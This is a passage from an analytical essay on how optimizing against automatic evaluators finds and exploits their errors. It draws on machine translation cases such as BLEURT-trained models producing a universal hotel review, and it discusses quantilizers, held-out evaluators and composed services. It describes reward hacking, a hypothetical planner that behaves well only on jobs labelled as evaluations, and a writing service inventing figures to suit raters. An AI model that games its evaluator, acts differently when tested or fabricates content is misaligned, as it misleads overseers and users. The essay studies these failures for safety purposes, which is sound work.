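Ten bits is also enough to pick out one output in 1,000, so if the evaluator badly overrates one output in 1,000, a single choice from a pool of about that size can find it. The exploit from the earlier example needed five features and appeared once in 100,000 outputs, so finding it takes about 17 bits. Step-by-step search gets those bits in five steps of about 3.3 bits each.

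In best-of-n sampling, this information affects which answer the user gets without changing the model. Training stores it in the model's weights. For example, suppose a service opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly", and its evaluator wrongly gives those answers an extra point. If each update raises the odds of that opening by 5%, the service will use it in 99% of its answers after about 190 updates.

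The weights then encode a tendency that reflects the evaluator's error. An engineer could infer what the evaluator scored highly by comparing the service before and after training, but the service itself has no way to predict a score.

It is hard to keep all of this information out of a service. Even if the service learns only by copying human work, a developer who trains eight versions and keeps the highest-scoring one has passed on up to 3 bits of it.

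### A translator that wrote hotel reviews

Translation is a good test because it is Drexler's favourite example of a safe service. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained small translation models against automatic quality metrics. The models' training data consisted only of pairs of translated sentences, 4.3 million for English and German, so they had much less knowledge of the world than the translators Drexler had in mind.

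BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. BLEURT and COMET are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. BLEURT compares the translation with the reference, and COMET also uses the source sentence.

Yan and colleagues first trained each model in the usual way, to reproduce human translations. They then used *minimum risk training*, which repeats three steps:

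1. The model produces 12 candidate translations of a sentence.
2. The metric scores each candidate.
3. Training makes the high-scoring candidates more likely.

Even if training used only the identity of the best candidate, each sentence could convey up to 3.6 bits about the metric, so one pass through the 4.3 million sentences could convey up to 15 million bits. The real amount is surely much smaller, because the scores repeat much of the same information, but finding an exploit doesn't take millions of bits.

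The researchers tested six metrics on translation in both directions between English and German, Chinese and Finnish. While they optimized one metric, they tracked the others. Some of their results for English to German were:

| Metric used for training | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −574% |
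| COMET | +13% | −15% | +13% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +5% |

(A fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative.)

For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the model trained on BLEURT produced the same garbled German hotel review instead of a translation. The review praised the location and the staff. For another 386 sentences, the model produced a copy that differed by one capital letter, bringing the total to 36% of the test. BLEURT gave the review 0.87 when the reference translation was "123" and 0.90 when it was the letter "a". Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations because they score well against any reference. The German-to-English model trained on BARTScore had a different universal translation, which repeated the word "Mallorca".

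The hotel review came from the training data, an English–German corpus with many hotel reviews, so the model could easily produce similar sentences. BLEURT's training data also came partly from translation corpora, which Yan and colleagues suggest is why it did not penalize them. The model therefore started close to sentences that the metric scored wrongly.

The same training procedure did not cause this damage with COMET, or with BLEURT when the model translated into English. None of the translation systems had a model of its evaluator, so the difference came from the evaluator.

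The hotel review is adversarial Goodhart on the exploitation reading but extremal Goodhart on the rival-goal reading, because nobody wanted hotel reviews and optimization pushed the model into a region where BLEURT no longer tracked quality. Yan and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that people could use universal translations to attack metrics. If a company submitted the same review to win a contest scored by BLEURT, the review would be adversarial Goodhart on both readings.

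### Larger translators and newer metrics

Learned metrics are now a common training signal for translation. A sentence usually has several good translations, so a simple rule can't check whether an answer is correct. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) uses learned metrics as rewards for this reason.

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with MetricX, which can score a translation without a human reference. It compares the source with the translation but can't check whether the translation is in the language the user asked for. An 8-billion-parameter model produced 7.67% of its translations in the wrong language before this training and 92.43% after it.

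The researchers added a check on the language, which reduced the share to 3.96%, but the translations were still too long, averaging 79 tokens (words or parts of words) against 62 for human references. A further check, which matched words in the source to words in the translation, brought the average down to 65. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, human judges preferred the resulting model's translation to the original model's in 42% of cases and rated it worse in about 24%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and about 10%. Better evaluation made the training useful without changing the information the model had about its evaluator.

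In preliminary experiments, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters learned to write every translation twice. This exploited MetricX's ability to compare a translation with a reference if the input includes one. MetricX treated the second copy as the reference, and the translation matched it perfectly. The larger models never repeated their translations this way.

Trial and error can explain repetitive output that exploits the metric, even if the model doesn't understand the metric's input format. Small models repeat themselves by accident, and training would reinforce any repetition that raised the score. An exploit that looks clever is therefore weak evidence that a system models its evaluator.

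Selection can cause the same kind of failure without any training. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) had seven models translate 3,277 documents, producing up to 26 candidates for each, and used quality metrics to pick the best. A language detector flagged 154 of the winners as being in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms, leaving 145, or 4.4% of the documents. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Subtracting points for the wrong language removed all 154 flagged translations.

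In the 2025 contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but did considerably worse with human judges. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, say this may be because its developers trained it on scores from automatic evaluators.

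The largest gap was for Egyptian Arabic, where Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic metrics but human judges gave it 3.2 out of 100, compared with 77 for GPT-4.1. It probably scored so low because it wrote Modern Standard Arabic, as the contest's systems often did. This error resembles the wrong-language translations that MetricX rewarded. However, human judges ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT joint first for Italian and Korean.

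The contest also shows how hard it can be to identify an adversary, because developers with different motives could have produced the same model. The developers presumably wanted to win, and if they trained on metrics to raise their rank, they had a rival goal. If they did so only because they thought it would improve the translations, they were honest users of a faulty proxy.

### Which failures does ignorance prevent?

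*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against combining different kinds of reward hacking into a single rate. It recommends reporting whether a system could inspect the tests or scoring code, and whether its behaviour continued after somebody closed the loophole. Failures should also be kept separate when judging a service that has no model of its evaluator, because that ignorance helps with some failures and not others.

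| Failure | What it needs | Does a knowledge-poor service avoid it? | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind exploitation | Errors that a search can reach, and a score that influences the search | No | Better evaluators, held-out evaluators, weaker selection |
| Reasoned exploitation | An evaluator model | Yes, unless another system supplies the model | Limits on information about scoring |
| Good behaviour only while tested | A way to tell tests from use, and a rival goal if the behaviour is deliberate | It avoids the deliberate kind but can still learn a reflex | Tests that resemble real use, and checks during use |
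| Manipulation by outsiders | A person with a rival goal who can influence the inputs or the evaluator | No | Protected data, independent sources, rules that allow for gaming |

If its tests always had the same format, a service could acquire a reflex like that of Charles Ofria's digital organisms, which stopped replicating when they received his test inputs. The reflex would probably no longer help the service if the format changed.

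A narrow service that knows little about people may be easier for outsiders to manipulate. A booking assistant that has never learned that some hotels buy reviews has no reason to doubt a sudden run of five-star ratings. Knowing more about people would help it detect this kind of manipulation, but could also help it model its own evaluator.

Outsiders can also target the evaluator's data. *REBEAL* (2026) measured how errors in the human references change the way metrics rank nine translation systems. Five of the seven kinds of error changed the order of at most two of the 36 pairs of systems, but swapping names in the references made two of the metrics reverse eight pairs each. The paper studies contaminated references rather than deliberate attacks, but a person who could edit the references could exploit the same weakness, and the translation systems would have no way to detect it.

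### Held-out evaluators

A *held-out evaluator* judges a system but has no influence on its training or on the selection of its outputs. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025), for example, uses one metric to choose among candidate translations and five others to measure the result. It also uses human judges for English to Japanese. If the first metric's score rises while the held-out scores fall, the system may be exploiting errors in the first metric.

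The warning is reliable only if the evaluators make different errors. Suppose training has found 100 outputs that the first evaluator overrates. A second evaluator that overrates 1% of outputs, independently of the first, will expose about 99 of them. If it shares 80% of the first evaluator's errors, it will expose only about 20.

Shared errors are common in translation metrics. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used COMET to choose among 20 candidate translations from English to Chinese. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, and most other neural metrics rose too. But chrF, which compares sequences of characters with the reference, fell from 43.2 to 39.8, and BLEURT fell slightly. A developer using one of the neural metrics that rose as the held-out evaluator would have seen no problem.

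chrF isn't necessarily right, because a good translation can use different words from the reference. But in a separate comparison with human ratings, Pombal and colleagues found that COMET overrated the translations it had helped select. They also found that using BLEURT to choose translations inflated their COMET scores, though by less than using COMET itself. They attribute such overlaps to similar training data and designs.

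Agreement among several evaluators can be misleading. Kanojia and colleagues chose the candidate that best matched the other leading candidates, but 87 of the winners were still in the wrong language because several candidates in the same wrong language matched each other.

A held-out evaluator also gradually loses its independence as the developer uses it. If the developer tries 1,000 training methods and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that choice draws up to 10 bits of information from the evaluator, which is now part of the selection process. Human judges have the same problem, although they are usually too expensive to consult so often.

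A related remedy is to train against several evaluators at once. When Yan and colleagues combined BLEURT with either COMET or BERTScore, the hotel reviews disappeared. The entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of their variety, was 6.58 bits with BLEURT alone, equivalent to choosing among about 96 equally common sentences. With either combination it was 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 test sentences, so practically every translation was different. Yan and colleagues point out that their method can't reveal a flaw that all the metrics share.

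*RubricArmor* (2026) describes another method, for systems that learn from a list of scoring criteria. This method randomly drops some criteria in each training step so that the system never optimizes the same list twice. Dropping criteria doesn't fix their defects, so RubricArmor's own method repairs the list before training starts.

### Weaker selection and quantilizers

When nobody can find all of an evaluator's errors, developers can use its scores less aggressively by drawing fewer candidates, stopping training earlier, or keeping part of the original training objective. Yan and colleagues prevented collapse with the last method, taking 40% or 60% of the training signal from BLEURT and the rest from human translations, and the neural metrics still improved. Stopping before the collapse produced larger gains on the neural metrics but reduced BLEU and BERTScore. Early stopping also requires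 a way to tell when the collapse is about to begin, which BLEURT couldn't provide.

Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilization*, a form of weaker selection with a mathematical guarantee, in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's announcement of the paper illustrates the problem with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it accidentally causes a crash.

The quantilizer described earlier picks at random from the top fraction *f* of a trusted distribution, such as the plans that competent people would normally suggest. Suppose *p* is a plan's probability under the trusted distribution and *q* its probability under the quantilizer. Plans outside the top fraction have a *q* of zero, and each plan inside it becomes 1/*f* times as likely as before, so

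q ≤ p/f.

A plan's error is the amount by which the evaluator overrates it, or zero if the evaluator underrates it. Quantilizing can increase each plan's contribution to the average error by a factor of at most 1/*f*, so if the average error is at most *c* under the trusted distribution, it is at most *c*/*f* under the quantilizer.

For example, suppose one plan in 10,000 is a disaster that the evaluator overrates by 100 points, and the evaluator rates every other plan correctly. The average error is 0.01 points. If the disasters have the highest scores, a maximizer with enough search will choose one and lose 100 points. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% will choose a disaster one time in 100, for an average error of 1 point, which is exactly the limit.

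The guarantee holds wherever the errors are. Even an enemy who knew the quantilizer's rules and moved the errors to the worst possible places couldn't raise its expected error above *c*/*f*, as long as the average error stayed at *c*. This helps against blind exploitation because the developer doesn't have to know which plans the evaluator overrates.

But *c* is an average over the trusted distribution, so the guarantee fails if an adversary can change that distribution. Suppose the quantilizer takes its plans from public web pages, and somebody posts enough pages to make 1% of the plans disastrous. The average error rises to 1 point and the limit to 100. If the planted plans get the highest scores, they fill the whole top 1%, and the quantilizer always chooses a disastrous plan. The user therefore has to prevent adversaries from influencing the source of the plans, perhaps by using a collection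 made before anyone had a reason to manipulate it.

Repeated selection weakens the guarantee too. Choosing the best of 12 candidates makes any particular output at most 12 times as likely. If a translator wrote an irrelevant hotel review once in 10,000 sentences, one round of selection could raise this to at most 12 in 10,000. If the developer then trained the model to imitate the winners and repeated the process, the limit would be 144 in 10,000 after two rounds and 1,728 after three. After four rounds, the limit would exceed 10,000 in 10,000 and so no longer rule anything out. Minimum risk training takes smaller steps, but Yan and colleagues' model had been trained for 5,750 steps when its BLEURT score peaked.

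Quantilizers also give up some performance. If the best plan is one in a million, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% will hardly ever choose it. If one trusted plan in 10,000 would cause a catastrophic loss of a million points, *c* is already 100, so even mild selection carries an unacceptable risk. Quantilization suits tasks where ordinary plans are safe and a moderately good one is enough.

### What happens when services work together?

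Combining services can remove the protection a service gets from having no model of its evaluator. For example, a company might have a writing service that has no model of the people who rate its product descriptions, and an analysis service that studies past ratings. If the analysis shows that raters trust exact figures, and a coordinator turns this into a style instruction, the writing service might start adding exact figures, some of them invented.

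Together, the two services have a model of the evaluator and use it to choose outputs, even though the writing service has no information about why it received the instruction and the analysis service never writes a description. If the raters' preferences change, the analysis service can detect the change and send a new instruction, so the combined system can adapt in a way the writing service couldn't by itself.

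Kanojia and colleagues built a translation system in which one part received information about the evaluators from another. Metrics ranked the candidate translations, and then a language model, GPT-5.5, edited the top-ranked one. In one version, the model saw the metrics' scores for the top three candidates. It rewrote 99.5% of the documents, although most needed no correction, and lost some of their content. When it also saw the errors that a metric had marked, it rewrote 99.9%. It preserved more of the content when the researchers described the scores as unreliable hints and told it to make as few changes as possible.

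The editing shows how easily information about an evaluator can reach a service that lacked it, and that this information can change the service's work even when nobody asks it to raise a score. Even the most careful version of the editing made the average MetricX score worse, so this wasn't successful exploitation.

Developers can limit how much information services pass to each other. If a coordinator can send only one of eight fixed instructions, each message carries at most 3 bits. Over 1,000 tasks with one message each, that could still add up to 3,000 bits, so the limit works much better if the writing service starts each task with no memory of earlier ones. Developers also have to prevent the messages from influencing later training, which would be another form of memory.

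A combination of services can also meet both requirements for deliberate good behaviour during tests. Suppose a planning service has acquired a rival goal but can't recognize a test on its own, and a scheduling service labels some jobs "evaluation" to keep them out of the customer accounts. The scheduler has no reason to deceive anyone, but if the planner can read the label, it can behave well on those jobs and pursue its own goal on the others.

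Drexler lists the conditions for avoiding "emergent agent-like behaviors" as a subject for further study, so his model doesn't assume that a combination of safe services is always safe. Testing each service separately would miss the invented figures and the planner's use of the label. To find them, the developer would have to test the assembled system, for example by changing the raters' preferences or removing the evaluation label and checking whether the system behaves differently.
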